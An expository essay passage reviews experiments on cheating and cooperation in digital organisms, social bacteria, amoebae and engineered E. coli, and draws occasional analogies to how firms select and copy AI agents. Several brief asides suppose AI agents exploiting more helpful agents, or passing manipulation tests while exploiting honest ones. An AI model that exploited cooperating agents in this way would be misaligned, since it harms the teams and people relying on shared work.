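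Some complete programs evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran their copying routine, they took over its processor and used it to copy themselves. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of closely related programs. Shorter programs of 61 instructions then evolved that could multiply only next to a similar neighbour, because each relied on the other to pass control back to it. Eventually 27-instruction cheaters settled between these programs and seized control as it passed from one to the other. Close relatedness had allowed cooperation to evolve, but it did not keep out new cheaters.

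How far the programs shrank depended on how Ray divided processor time. When every program got the same amount per turn, short ones finished copying themselves sooner. Ray could also give programs time in proportion to their length, which removed this advantage. In long runs under that rule, programs stayed near 80 instructions for hundreds of millions of steps, then abruptly gave way to programs of 400 to 800. One run that favoured long programs produced some with more than 23,000 instructions. Competition to multiply therefore does not always shorten programs. Similarly, a long statement of values in an AI agent's prompt is a disadvantage only to the extent that its length slows the agent or makes it more expensive to run.

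### Programs that could steal energy

Tierra's parasites used their neighbours' code without directly damaging them. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) gave programs a way to take energy from one another and found that theft stayed rare even when partners met at random.

The experiment began with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of code for the Z80, an old type of processor. In every round, each program received 24 units of energy, of which it could store up to 255, and the system placed it with a partner in a shared 64-byte memory. Each instruction used one unit, and a program's chance of running the next instruction was proportional to its share of the pair's energy. At the end of the round, the system cut the memory in half and returned both halves to the population. Programs had no built-in copying command, so they could multiply only by evolving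 code that overwrote the partner. Such code can be as short as 11 bytes.

The instruction STEAL removed a fixed amount of energy from the partner, but the thief received only 80% of it and the rest was lost. Suppose two programs each use 11 units on copying, and a theft takes 16. Each gains 13 units over the round if neither steals, and 9.8 if both do. If only one steals, it gains 25.8 and its partner loses 3. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because stealing gives a program more immediate energy whatever its partner does, yet both gain more if neither steals than if both do.

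Self-copying programs evolved from the random code, and they seldom stole, either at several fixed sizes of theft or when they could set the size themselves. Continual mutation might have been breaking the STEAL instruction, so Jha and colleagues repeated the test without mutation, starting with a few working copiers and a few thieves. Thieves remained below 20% of the population.

One proposed explanation is that thieves starve. If a program steals an amount δ at every step and keeps a fraction α of it, each step drains the pair's energy by 1 + (1 − α)δ. Copying takes L steps, and two programs with no savings start with 2ε units, where ε is the energy each receives per round. They run out before the thief finishes copying itself if

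2ε < L(1 + (1 − α)δ).

With the standard settings and an 11-step copier, this happens when δ exceeds about 17. In the test without mutation, thieves did much worse when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16, as the formula predicts.

A wider set of runs fits the formula poorly. Jha and colleagues combined four values of α with six theft sizes, from 4 to 64 units, and ran each combination ten times. They also shortened STEAL to a single byte to make it evolve more easily. The table compares the starvation point calculated from the formula with the average share of thieves.

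| Share of stolen energy kept (α) | Theft size above which an 11-step thief starves | Average share of thieves |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.5 | 21% |
| 50% | 6.7 | 17% |
| 75% | 13.5 | 21% |
| 95% | 67 | 20% |

Thieves made up nearly the same share of the population in the top row, where five of the six theft sizes exceed the limit, as in the bottom row, where none do. If starvation decided the outcome, they should have been rare in the top row and much more common in the bottom row. Their share also did not fall steadily as thefts grew larger. It averaged 31% at 16 units, 8% at 24 and 30% at 64. The limit may not hold for evolved programs, because the formula ignores saved energy and assumes theft at every step. Jha and colleagues also conclude that wasteful theft is not enough to explain the result.

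Another part of the explanation is that copying and theft happen in the same encounter. When a program overwrites its partner, the new copy inherits the energy left in the partner's half of the memory. A program that steals from a partner and then overwrites it therefore takes energy from its own offspring and wastes a fifth of what it takes. Programs that don't steal can also build up energy, which lets them act faster in later encounters. In one recorded encounter, a thief drained its partner until it had more energy than the partner, but the partner still overwrote the thief's STEAL instruction and then began copying itself over the rest.

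### How the timing of copying changes the winner

To isolate this effect, Jha and colleagues built a much simpler model of 1,000 agents that met at random. Each agent always cooperated or always defected. Two cooperators gained 2 units of energy each, and two defectors lost 0.5 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector gained 3.5 and the cooperator lost 2. In each encounter one agent's strategy replaced the other's, and an agent's chance of having its strategy copied equalled its share of the pair's energy. The researchers changed only the order of events.

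| Order of events | Type that took over |
|---|---|
| Interact, choose the winner by the new energy levels, copy | Defectors |
| Choose the winner by the old energy levels, interact, copy | Cooperators |
| Choose the winner by the old energy levels, copy, interact | Cooperators |

Suppose a cooperator and a defector each have 10 units of energy. If they interact first, the cooperator ends up with 8 and the defector with 13.5, so the defector has a 63% chance of replacing the cooperator. If the system picks the winner before they interact, each has a 50% chance, and the winner's strategy takes over both positions and all their energy, including the defector's gains. Exploiting a partner then brings no advantage in that encounter. Pairs of cooperators still gain energy and pairs of defectors lose it, which affects who wins later.

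If copying happens before two agents interact, they already share the same strategy when they help or harm each other. Under Hamilton's rule, their relatedness is then complete, even though they met at random. Selection can therefore favour cooperation even in a well-mixed population.

In a further version, agents inherited their timing rule along with their strategy. Cooperators took over when mutual defection reduced the pair's energy or left it unchanged, and they kept a substantial share even when mutual defection increased it. If a firm copies whichever AI agent earned more in the latest joint task, its procedure resembles the order in which defectors won. Choosing based on records from before the task would remove the immediate reward for exploiting a partner, but the gains could still count in later choices if the exploiter kept them.

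### Where random mixing failed, and what "cooperative" meant

Random mixing worked less well when Jha and colleagues placed the Z80 programs on a grid in which some locations supplied much more energy than others. Programs that met partners from anywhere on the grid remained simple and low in energy. The researchers call this collapse, although the programs did not die out. Programs that met only their four nearest neighbours became more complex and kept much more energy. Efficient copiers appeared first in the rich areas and later spread into the poor ones. With equal energy across the grid, both arrangements kept theft low, but local meetings still produced more complex programs.

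The researchers also let programs earn energy through simple arithmetic. A program could work alone, adding a number of its own to an input, or try a joint problem, adding its input to its partner's. Two programs that both solved the joint problem earned more than two that both worked alone, but a program that worked alone earned most when its partner chose the joint problem. The programs mostly evolved to solve the joint problem, especially when they met only neighbours. Joint solutions became much rarer when the programs had to evolve their own way of passing inputs to each other.

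Theft did spread in one variant, where the program with more energy always ran first and programs could also give energy away. When each theft was fixed at 16 units, stealing became common in one version of this variant, even though programs met only neighbours. Theft is therefore not always low among programs that share an energy supply.

"Cooperative" also has a narrow meaning in these experiments. It describes a program that doesn't steal energy while copying itself, but that still multiplies by overwriting its partner's code. The surviving programs avoided wasting a resource that their own copies could use, which is far from concern for their partners.

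Jha and colleagues note that they tested only one kind of machine code and a simplified dilemma. They also left out theft without waste, because it would remove the dilemma. Their programs had full access to each other's memory, which the researchers compare to AI agents sharing prompts and problem-solving tools. Many real systems restrict such access, and an agent that cannot rewrite its partner could not disable a thief the way these programs did.

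## Social bacteria grown in liquid: the loss and recovery of cooperation

A population can lose a cooperative trait because the trait has no use where the population lives, or because cheaters exploit the individuals that still have it. Researchers have produced both kinds of loss in the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* and have also seen cooperation return.

Groups of *M. xanthus* cells feed on other bacteria, killing and digesting them with secreted antibiotics and enzymes. *Myxobacteria* (Muñoz-Dorado, Marcos-Torres and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways the cells move across surfaces. A cell can glide alone, but most travel in groups by extending and retracting hair-like filaments called pili, which works only when other cells are within reach. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. Only a small minority become spores, according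 to *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, and the others die or remain ordinary rod-shaped cells. Most cells therefore help others become spores without becoming spores themselves.

### Twelve populations in shaken broth

In 1995 Gregory Velicer, working with Lenski and Lee Kroos, started twelve populations of *M. xanthus*, all descended from a single recent ancestor. *MyxoEE-1*, a summary by Velicer's laboratory, describes the design. The bacteria grew in shaken, nutrient-rich broth, and every day for 1,000 generations the experimenters moved 1% of each population to fresh broth. The bacteria had no surface to cross and never starved, so group movement and fruiting bodies were useless to them.

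All twelve populations lost some or all of their group motility. Most also became much worse at forming fruiting bodies and spores, though the decline differed between populations.

As the ribose case showed, parallel losses do not prove that selection favoured them. Velicer, Lenski and Kroos reported a more direct test in 2002. They had traced the loss of group motility in most of the populations, at least in part, to mutations in the genes for pili. When they gave the evolved bacteria working copies of these genes, the bacteria regained some or all of their group motility and got better at forming fruiting bodies and spores, but competed less well in broth. Deliberately deleting pilus genes gave bacteria an advantage in broth.

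Selection in the broth therefore favoured the loss of working pili, and the bacteria lost some of their ability to form fruiting bodies as a side effect. This is antagonistic pleiotropy, whereas Lenski's *E. coli* lost the ability to use many foods through the slow accumulation of mutations.

Plentiful food was not enough to cause the decline. *Hidden paths to endless forms most wonderful* analyses a later experiment in which *M. xanthus* had abundant food but grew on agar. On hard agar, where the bacteria used both kinds of movement, they largely kept the ability to form fruiting bodies. On soft agar, where they used only group movement, they tended to lose it. Pili drive group movement, so using them was evidently not enough to preserve the rest of fruiting-body formation. Bacteria that fed on *E. coli* also kept far more of the ability than those that fed on *Bacillus subtilis*. These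 differences would have been hard to predict from a list of the functions the bacteria needed.

### How disuse produced cheaters

*Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* defines a cheater as a strain that is worse than a cooperator at the cooperative trait and gains an advantage over the cooperator by exploiting it when the two are together. A strain that sporulates poorly is therefore not necessarily a cheater, because one damaged by disuse might do badly whichever strains it is mixed with.

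Velicer, Kroos and Lenski mixed defective strains with their normal ancestor and starved the mixtures. Bacteria from several of the broth-grown populations, and two mutants with known defects in their developmental genes, made up a larger share of the spores than of the starting mixture. Cheaters of this kind make too little of the signals that coordinate a fruiting body, but they can respond to signals from normal neighbours.

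The advantage can be very large. In *Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development*, a cheater that made up 1% of the starting cells produced about 25% of the spores after one round of starvation. Its ratio to the normal strain rose 33-fold, from 1:99 to about 1:3.

The broth-grown populations never formed fruiting bodies while they were evolving, so they had no opportunity to cheat. Their ability to exploit others arose without selection for it, as a by-product of adapting to broth. *Indirect evolution of social fitness inequalities and facultative social exploitation* applies the same reasoning to more than 100 populations that researchers had selected for spreading across agar. None had gone through starvation, so any change in how they competed inside a fruiting body must also have arisen without selection for that ability. An AI agent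 tuned only on solitary work might similarly exploit more helpful agents when a firm later puts it in a team with them, even though nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

### Rare cheaters, common cheaters and population crashes

A cheater's advantage depends on how common cheaters are. If a 33-fold advantage stayed constant, a second round of starvation would take the cheater from 25% of the population to about 92%, but Velicer's group found that cheaters which beat cooperators when rare lose to them once cheaters exceed a certain share of the population. Hoang, Franklin and colleagues (*Short-range C-signaling restricts cheating behavior during Myxococcus xanthus development*, 2024) studied a mutant deficient in a signal that works only over short distances, and found that it could cheat only when the starting mixture contained enough normal cells. As cheaters become common, fewer of them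 have a signalling neighbour, whereas a cooperator presumably benefits from some of its own signal.

This effect can keep cooperators from disappearing, but it doesn't guarantee that the population survives. *MyxoEE-2* describes an experiment in which Velicer's group paired each of three cheaters with the same cooperator. The cheaters began at 1%, and the mixtures went through five cycles of growth in broth followed by five days of starvation on agar. In some mixtures, cheaters and cooperators coexisted for long periods. In others, the cheaters became so common that the population crashed, and some of these crashes left only cooperators alive.

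Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'* gives a bleaker account, in which most mixtures of cheaters and cooperators died out. Velicer's laboratory places more emphasis on coexistence. In either case, selection can turn against cheaters too late to save the population. A rule that removes the advantage of cheating once half the population cheats is little help if the population cannot survive with that many cheaters.

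### A cheater that became a cooperator

After one crash, a cheater that could not form fruiting bodies by itself mutated into a strain that could. The researchers named the new strain Phoenix. It produced more surviving cells than either original strain and displaced the original cooperator, and its cheating parent could not exploit it.

Phoenix kept all 14 mutations that its cheater parent had accumulated in broth. According to *Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs*, it differed from the parent by a single letter of DNA. The change disabled Pxr, a small RNA molecule that normally stops cells from starting a fruiting body while they have food. In the parent, Pxr had kept blocking the process even during starvation. Without this block, Phoenix could form fruiting bodies again.

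The cheater recovered this easily because it still had most of the working genes for building a fruiting body. A lineage in which those genes had decayed could not have recovered through one mutation. The cheater also depended on cooperators to carry it through starvation until the right mutation occurred. Phoenix is therefore weak evidence that lost cooperation will usually return.

Phoenix's resistance to cheating may be connected to when it starts to develop. Bacteria without working Pxr can begin to form fruiting bodies while nutrients are still plentiful. A mutation in a different gene, *rpoB*, also makes bacteria start at higher nutrient levels, and it took away the advantage of the cheater that had risen from 1% to 25%. So two different mutations that make development start earlier each stop a cheater, though the exact mechanism could differ.

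Group movement has also returned through a new mechanism. The Max Planck Society's *Watching social behaviour evolve* (2003) reports experiments in which Velicer and Yuen-tsu Yu began with bacteria that could not move socially because they lacked pili. Some of the bacteria's descendants evolved cooperative swarming without pili.

### Cooperators that evolved to suppress cheaters

Manhes and Velicer examined what happens when cooperators can evolve but cheaters cannot. The laboratory's summary, *MyxoEE-5*, describes four populations of cooperators that alternated for 20 cycles between growth in liquid and starvation alongside a cheater. In each cycle the experimenters killed the cheater with an antibiotic and later added more of the original cheater strain. The cooperators carried a resistance gene, so they survived and continued to evolve.

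The cheater outcompeted the cooperators inside fruiting bodies at the start, but by the end the cooperators outcompeted it. They could also suppress other cheaters they had never encountered. When the researchers combined an evolved population, its cooperative ancestor and the cheater, the ancestor also benefited from the suppression. *The Limits of Our Explanation* notes that the mechanism is unknown, although researchers suspect a substance that inhibits the cheater.

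The evolved populations were less cooperative in other respects. They made fewer spores than their ancestor when no cheater was present, and they could cheat on that ancestor. Selection had rewarded them for beating one opponent, and a population can do that and still exploit a more generous partner. Similarly, a test that selects AI agents for resisting manipulation could pass agents that exploit honest ones, unless someone also checks for that.

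Keeping the cheater constant also made it easier for the cooperators to suppress. In a natural population, the cheater could have evolved a response, so the experiment shows that suppression can evolve but not how long it would last.

### What repeated bottlenecks preserved and harmed

A bottleneck, a sharp cut in numbers, should help cooperation if a few survivors start a population of close relatives. Brockhurst tested this in *Population Bottlenecks Promote Cooperation in Bacterial Biofilms* (2007) with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that cooperates to build surface films. Every four days, Brockhurst cut the populations to between a thousand and a hundred million cells. Cheaters became more common when more cells survived the cut.

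That experiment followed a single cooperative trait. *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits* (Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) followed four in *M. xanthus*: growth on proteins that the cells digest externally, spore formation, germination and predation. Each depends partly on substances that cells release and their neighbours can use.

Each cycle began with growth in liquid. The researchers then starved the bacteria on agar, heated them to kill any cells that had not become spores, and placed the spores on a lawn of *E. coli*, where they had to germinate and hunt. After four days, the researchers moved either 1% or 15% of the population to fresh liquid. They ran ten cycles, with four populations in each treatment, and compared the evolved bacteria with their ancestors.

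| Trait | After 1% transfers | After 15% transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Spore formation | About the same | Much lower |
| Growth in liquid | Higher | About the same |
| Predation | Lower | Higher in two of three strains |
| Germination | Lower | Higher |
| Success against the ancestor over two full cycles | About equal | Higher |

The tighter bottleneck preserved spore formation and improved growth, but it harmed predation and germination. After four hours, all the spores of the tested strain from the 15% treatment had germinated, compared with none from the 1% treatment.

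The germination test included only these two evolved strains, and the detailed measurements of the other traits came from one population per treatment. Only the visible differences in fruiting bodies were consistent across all replicate populations, so the results for predation and germination need confirmation in the other populations.

Kalathera and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to a trade-off between making spores and germinating. Among 13 strains they collected from soil, those that made more spores tended to germinate less well (correlation −0.60). Selection was also stronger on forming spores than on germinating quickly, because a cell that failed to form a spore died, while a slow germinator had four days on the *E. coli* lawn to catch up.

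The researchers also argue that the tighter bottleneck raised relatedness and removed exploiters. But the 1% transfers carried about 100,000 cells. An exploiter that made up one cell in a thousand would have sent about 100 cells into the next cycle, so chance alone would rarely have removed it. Populations in both treatments regrew to the same density before starvation, so a population cut to 1% needed about four more doublings than an equally large one cut to 15%. That extra growth could have strengthened selection for fast growers without any change in relatedness.

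The researchers' own computer model gives another reason for caution, because changing only the bottleneck size had no effect in it. To reproduce the results, they had to assume that spore formation harmed the individual less in the 1% treatment than in the 15% treatment, and that the benefits of germination were shared less widely. The model does not explain why the treatments would differ in these ways.

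The evidence for exploitation is stronger in the 15% treatment, where some bacteria made many spores and others made few. When the researchers mixed one strain of each kind, the poor spore-former did better than it did alone, and the good one did worse. They traced much of the loss of spore formation to one mutation in a regulatory gene. Bacteria with this mutation made far fewer spores alone than the ancestor did, yet outcompeted it in a mixture and reduced its spore production. This is cheating in the strict sense, and it complicates the last row of the table. The 15% strains beat their ancestor when it was there to help them form spores, but they would not necessarily survive starvation better without its help.

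In the 1% treatment, the sequenced strains shared a mutation that probably disabled a regulator of the chemicals used in predation. Kalathera and colleagues suspect that making less of these chemicals freed resources for growth, but they could not move the mutation between strains to test this. If they are right, the mutation improved one cooperative trait and damaged another.

### Amoebae kept out of their social cycle

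The amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* also builds fruiting bodies when it starves, although it is only distantly related to bacteria. Its cells gather into a slug, which crawls towards light and then forms a stalk with spores on top. About 20% of the cells die to make the stalk. In a mixed group, a lineage that contributes less to the stalk can gain a larger share of the spores.

In *Reduced social function in experimentally evolved Dictyostelium discoideum* (2023), Larsen, Jahan and colleagues grew 30 populations from ten wild strains under conditions that prevented this cycle. Every 48 hours, before the amoebae could starve and gather, the researchers moved 0.5% of them to a fresh plate of bacteria. The 30 transfers amount to about 230 generations if the populations fully regrew each time.

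The evolved amoebae produced 26.3% more cells in 48 hours than their ancestors, but their slugs travelled 12.2% less far. When each population was mixed equally with an unrelated test strain, the ancestors produced an average of 54.27% of the spores and the evolved amoebae produced 51.07%. On their own, the evolved amoebae still turned starving cells into spores as efficiently as their ancestors, so the decline was specific to competition within mixed groups.

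Some of Velicer's bacteria became cheaters when their social behavior went unused, while the amoebae became slightly worse at cheating or at resisting it. Larsen and colleagues infer that wild amoebae have adaptations for social conflict, which decay when the conflict stops. They think trade-offs with growth are a more likely cause of this decay than chance, but they did not test the two separately.

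Cheating evolves readily when *Dictyostelium* does go through its social cycle in the laboratory. In earlier experiments that mixed amoebae and let them form fruiting bodies, cheaters that could not form fruiting bodies on their own spread through the population and sometimes caused it to crash. Yet a search of 1,039 spores from 75 wild fruiting bodies found no such cheaters. The amoebae in a wild fruiting body are very closely related, probably because they grow and disperse in ways that keep relatives together. A cheater would therefore seldom find cooperators to exploit.

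## Bacteria sorted into groups: when producers of a shared good survive

Cheaters seem to be rare among wild amoebae because relatives stay together. In the laboratory, researchers can decide which bacteria share a tube and how many descendants each tube contributes to the next round. They have found that some arrangements preserve a shared product that slows the growth of the bacteria that make it, while the same strains lose the product under other arrangements.

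### Iron-gathering molecules as a public good

Bacteria need iron, but most of the iron around them is insoluble, and an infected host withholds some of the rest. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, releases siderophores, molecules that bind iron so that cells can take it up, including neighbouring cells that made no siderophores. In *The Social Lives of Microbes*, West, Diggle and colleagues (2007) therefore treat siderophores as a public good, something that one individual uses resources to make and others can use.

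Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling tested this in 2004 with a normal strain and a mutant that could not make pyoverdine, the main siderophore. When iron was plentiful, the mutant grew faster than the normal strain, so making pyoverdine slows growth. When iron was scarce, pure cultures of producers outgrew pure cultures of mutants. In mixtures, however, the mutants used the producers' pyoverdine and became more common. Pyoverdine is green, so the researchers could count the two types by the colour of their colonies.

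### High relatedness, and who competes with whom

Griffin's team then varied relatedness and the scale of competition independently. The scale is whether individuals compete mainly within their own group (local) or with the whole population (global).

Each population occupied 12 tubes, and half of its bacteria were producers at the start. To create high relatedness, the researchers founded each tube from a single clone, so producers grew only with producers. To create low relatedness, they founded each tube from two clones, so producers and cheaters could share a tube.

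For global competition, the team pooled all the tubes and picked colonies from the pool, so tubes with more growth had more descendants in the next round. For local competition, they took the same number of colonies from every tube. They ran four populations under each combination for six rounds of about seven generations each.

*Repression of competition favours cooperation* (Kümmerli, van den Berg and colleagues, 2010) gives growth figures for the strains in this experiment. Mutants grown alone reached 63% of the density of producers grown alone. Tubes started with equal numbers of both types grew almost as dense as producers alone, but ended with 1.78 mutants for every producer. The table shows the share of producers these figures predict after six rounds, ignoring chance and new mutations, beside the direction of change Griffin's team observed.

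| Founders of each tube | Competition | Producers predicted after six rounds | Observed change in producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clone | Global | 94% | Rose |
| One clone | Local | 50% | No significant change |
| Two clones | Global | 31% | Fell |
| Two clones | Local | 11% | Fell |

With one clone per tube and global competition, cheaters had no producers to exploit, and producers left more descendants because they grew more densely. With two clones per tube, cheaters gained on producers in every mixed tube. Global competition still slowed the producers' decline, because some tubes received two producer clones by chance and outgrew the tubes that had only cheaters.

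The combination of one clone and local competition shows that relatedness alone is not enough to favor producers. Relatedness was as high as it could be, and the producers still grew more densely than the cheaters. But a dense tube supplied no more colonies than a sparse one, so their extra growth gained them nothing. The relatives they helped had to compete with one another for a fixed number of places.

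The formula for relatedness leads to the same conclusion, because it compares an individual's partners with random members of the population. If individuals compete only inside their own tube, that population is the tube. An individual's partners are then no more similar to it than its competitors are, so relatedness measured against those competitors is zero. The theorist Steven Frank accounted for this by adding a term to Hamilton's rule for the proportion of competition that is local. When all competition is local, helping even close relatives brings no advantage.

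Outside the laboratory, relatedness and local competition usually change together, because offspring that stay near their birthplace live among relatives but also compete with them for food and space. In *Limited Dispersal, Budding Dispersal, and Cooperation*, Kümmerli, Gardner and colleagues (2009) found in experiments with *P. aeruginosa* that keeping bacteria close to home did not favour producers. This supports the biologist Peter Taylor's prediction that, in the simplest case, the benefit of relatedness and the harm from local competition cancel exactly.

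Producers did gain when the bacteria moved in groups, which biologists call budding dispersal. Bacteria that move together stay among relatives and escape competition with the relatives they left behind. Gardner and West had worked this out mathematically in *Demography, altruism, and the benefits of budding*. They note that budding dispersal occurs at many levels of life, from early protocells to birds and mammals that breed cooperatively.

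Local competition can also favour harmful behaviour. In *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, Inglis, Roberts and colleagues found that spiteful strains, which harm themselves as well as their victims, did better under local than under global competition. This makes sense, because an individual that competes only with its neighbours can gain by setting them back.

A firm that runs teams of AI agents could create either kind of competition, depending on how it allocates copies. If every team receives the same number of copies regardless of its results, an agent that helps its teammates strengthens its only competitors. If successful teams receive more copies, helping can benefit the agents that do it, provided they are mostly teamed with one another.

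### Equal chances inside a mixed group

In 2010, Kümmerli and colleagues found another way to protect producers without raising relatedness. For each population, they started 18 tubes with two colonies per tube. After a day's growth, they spread the contents of each tube on a plate and picked plates at random to start the next round, giving denser plates a higher chance. Competition between tubes was therefore global.

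The treatments differed only in how the researchers chose a colony from a plate that held both types. In the control, the chance of choosing a cheater equalled the cheaters' share of the plate, which was usually more than half. In the other treatment, the two types were equally likely to be chosen, so a cheater gained nothing by outgrowing the producers in its tube. It could leave more descendants only if the whole tube grew better.

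After 12 rounds, producers made up an average of 95.8% of the equal-chance populations and 36.1% of the control populations. They had completely taken over three of the four equal-chance populations and made up 83% of the fourth. Relatedness did not differ significantly between the treatments.

Hamilton's rule, applied to the growth measurements, explains the difference. Relatedness was about 0.49, the benefit of being in a tube of producers was 0.37, and the loss from being exploited was 0.17. Relatedness times benefit was 0.18, barely more than the loss, and producers in the control showed no clear trend. Equal chances reduced the loss to zero, which gave producers a net benefit of 0.18.

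The control average comes from three populations because the researchers excluded a fourth, in which a new producer strain evolved. This strain grew to about twice the density of its ancestor, outcompeted the cheaters in mixtures and took over. The exclusion made the comparison cleaner, because the fourth population was no longer a test of the original strains, but it also removed the only control population in which producers won. That population shows that producers can sometimes escape exploitation through mutation.

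An AI developer could use a similar rule and, after a team succeeds, give each member's lineage the same chance of being copied, regardless of which member earned most. The developer would have to tell the lineages apart but would not need to know which one was exploiting the others.

### Losing in every group and rising overall

Mixed groups can still favour producers overall, even when cheaters have the advantage inside each group. A trend that holds in every group can reverse when the groups are combined, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. *Cooperation in microbial communities and their biotechnological applications* gives a well-known example. In the early 1970s the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate school and 35% of the women, mostly because women more often applied to the departments that were hardest to enter.

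A similar reversal can happen when groups of bacteria grow by different amounts. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells at the start | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Producers at the start | 80 (80%) | 20 (20%) | 100 (50%) |
| Cells after growth | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Producers after growth | 750 (75%) | 30 (15%) | 780 (65%) |

Producers lose five percentage points in each group, but their overall share rises by fifteen because group A, where most of them live, grows tenfold while group B only doubles. Group A therefore goes from half of the total population to five sixths.

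Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, express the condition for a reversal with Price's equation. If p is the share of producers in a group at the start, w is the factor by which the group grows, Δ marks a change, and angle brackets mark an average over groups of equal starting size, then

⟨w⟩ × Δ(overall share) = cov(w, p) + ⟨w × Δp⟩.

The covariance measures how strongly growth increases with the share of producers, and the last term measures the producers' losses inside the groups. The producers' overall share rises whenever the covariance is larger than these losses. In the example, the covariance is 1.2, the last term is −0.3 and the average growth is 6, so the share rises by (1.2 − 0.3) ÷ 6 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

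### Engineered *E. coli* that share a signal

Chuang and colleagues built two strains of *E. coli* to test this. Producers released a small signalling molecule that passes through cell membranes and switches on a gene for resistance to the antibiotic chloramphenicol. Non-producers carried the same resistance gene but made no signal, so they depended on nearby producers for protection. Producers grew more slowly because they made both the signal and a fluorescent marker that identified them.

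The researchers prepared cultures with different shares of producers and grew them in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. In every mixture, the non-producers grew faster than the producers. But cultures that started with a larger share of producers grew much larger, and the correlation between starting share and final size was 0.988. When the researchers pooled equal volumes of the ten mixed cultures, the overall share of producers had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points.

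In that experiment, the researchers deliberately made the starting cultures different from one another. To see whether chance could create such differences, they heavily diluted a single mixture and put a small number of cells in each of 288 small wells. The average number of founding cells per well ranged from 2.4 to 200 across tests, and the producers' share of the total population rose only when that number was small enough.

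Small numbers of founders matter because they make groups differ in their share of producers. If each group has exactly two founders from an evenly split population, a quarter of the groups contain only producers, a quarter contain only non-producers and half are mixed. With 200 founders per group, about 95% of the groups contain between 43% and 57% producers. These groups grow by similar amounts, so the covariance is too small to make up for the producers' losses within each group.

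This is also an effect of relatedness. Each founder's descendants stay in its well, so when two random cells found a well and grow about equally, a cell shares a founder with about half of its neighbours. This makes relatedness about one half, close to the 0.49 in the iron experiment. With 200 founders, relatedness is about 0.005. Even the tighter bottleneck in the *Myxococcus* experiment let through far too many cells to raise relatedness in this way.

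Cooperation can survive cheaters even when each round starts with many founders. *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (Bastiaans, 2016) describes a fungus whose colonies normally fuse and mix their cell nuclei. Researchers compared eight lines of the normal strain with eight lines of a mutant that could not fuse, over 31 rounds. Each round began with about a million spores. Without fusion, different lineages still stayed apart, as they do in the wells when founders are few, so a cheating nucleus could not enter a cooperative colony.

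### Why the groups must keep re-forming

Chuang and colleagues next tested whether the proportion of producers could keep rising. Starting with 10% producers, they grew the cells in wells with the antibiotic, pooled them, and diluted the pool again to two or three founders per well. After five rounds, more than 95% of the cells were producers. The ratio of producers to non-producers grew about 2.8-fold per round on average, even though producers were at a disadvantage in every mixed well.

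Repeated regrouping was essential. Suppose groups A and B in the invented example never mix, and producers in A keep losing five percentage points per round. The overall share of producers may rise for a while as A outgrows B, but it can never exceed the share in A. After seven rounds, the share in A is down to 45%, below the 50% at which the whole population started. Non-producers eventually take over any group that doesn't consist entirely of producers. Pooling and diluting creates new groups of producers before this happens.

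Timing also matters, because if Chuang and colleagues had let the cultures grow until they stopped, those that began with 20% and 80% producers would have reached similar sizes. The producers' share would still have fallen within each group, but the groups with more producers would no longer have grown more. A firm that compares teams of AI agents only after they have all reached the same limit, such as a fixed number of customers, would similarly miss what the more cooperative teams contributed.

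Kümmerli and colleagues doubt that such a strong reversal is common in nature. By their calculation, the benefit in the engineered system was 0.92 and the cost only 0.07. In the strains from Griffin's experiment, the benefit was 0.37 and the cost 0.28, so producers declined when two random clones shared a tube. The researchers argue that benefit and cost tend to rise together in natural systems, because a cell that releases more of a useful product also gives cheaters more to exploit. The engineered bacteria therefore show that the reversal is possible under favourable conditions, but they are a poor guide to how often it occurs.

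### Protection through incompatible products

Natural producers can also defend themselves by making a product that fewer unrelated cells can use. Niehus and colleagues (2017) note that a strain's siderophores fit its own receptors, so its members share them with one another. A rival without the right receptor cannot use the iron these siderophores bind, so they help relatives and can also deprive competitors of iron.

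Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues (2017), in *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron*, found strains that make little or no pyoverdine living alongside producers in many soil and pond communities. The non-producers carried genes for several kinds of receptor and could exploit any producer whose pyoverdine fitted one of them. Producers made different types of pyoverdine, which protected them from non-producers without a matching receptor. Selection apparently favours both cheating and resistance to it, so neither necessarily displaces the other permanently.

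Once production has declined, it seldom recovers. *The path to re-evolve cooperation is constrained in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* describes an experiment in which two mutants that made less pyoverdine than normal evolved for about 200 generations in six environments. Of the 720 clones tested afterwards, only 5 made considerably more pyoverdine than before, while 29 made much less or none. Phoenix, the *Myxococcus* cheater that recovered, was probably an exception, so a population structure that protects a value should be in place before the value is lost.

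### Mats that had to reproduce

The groups described so far were temporary. Researchers mixed the contents of the wells and tubes, and the groups left no offspring. Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, made groups reproduce and then selected among lines of groups.

The researchers used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which evolves mats when it grows in an unshaken tube. Some mutant cells overproduce a glue that holds their daughter cells together. Making the glue slows their growth, but the mat floats at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Smooth cells, which make no glue, then arise by further mutation. They share the oxygen without helping to hold the mat together, and as they multiply, the mat weakens and collapses.

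Hammerschmidt and colleagues asked whether these cheaters could become useful as seeds for new mats. They started each mat from a single mat-forming cell type and let it grow for six days. The mat then had to be intact and contain some smooth cells. The researchers moved only the smooth cells to fresh tubes, where they had three days to produce new mat-formers by mutation. One colony of the most common mat-former founded the next mat. A line that failed at any stage went extinct.

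In a first trial, all 120 lines were extinct by the sixth generation. Most died because they had not produced enough smooth cells (the cheaters) in time.

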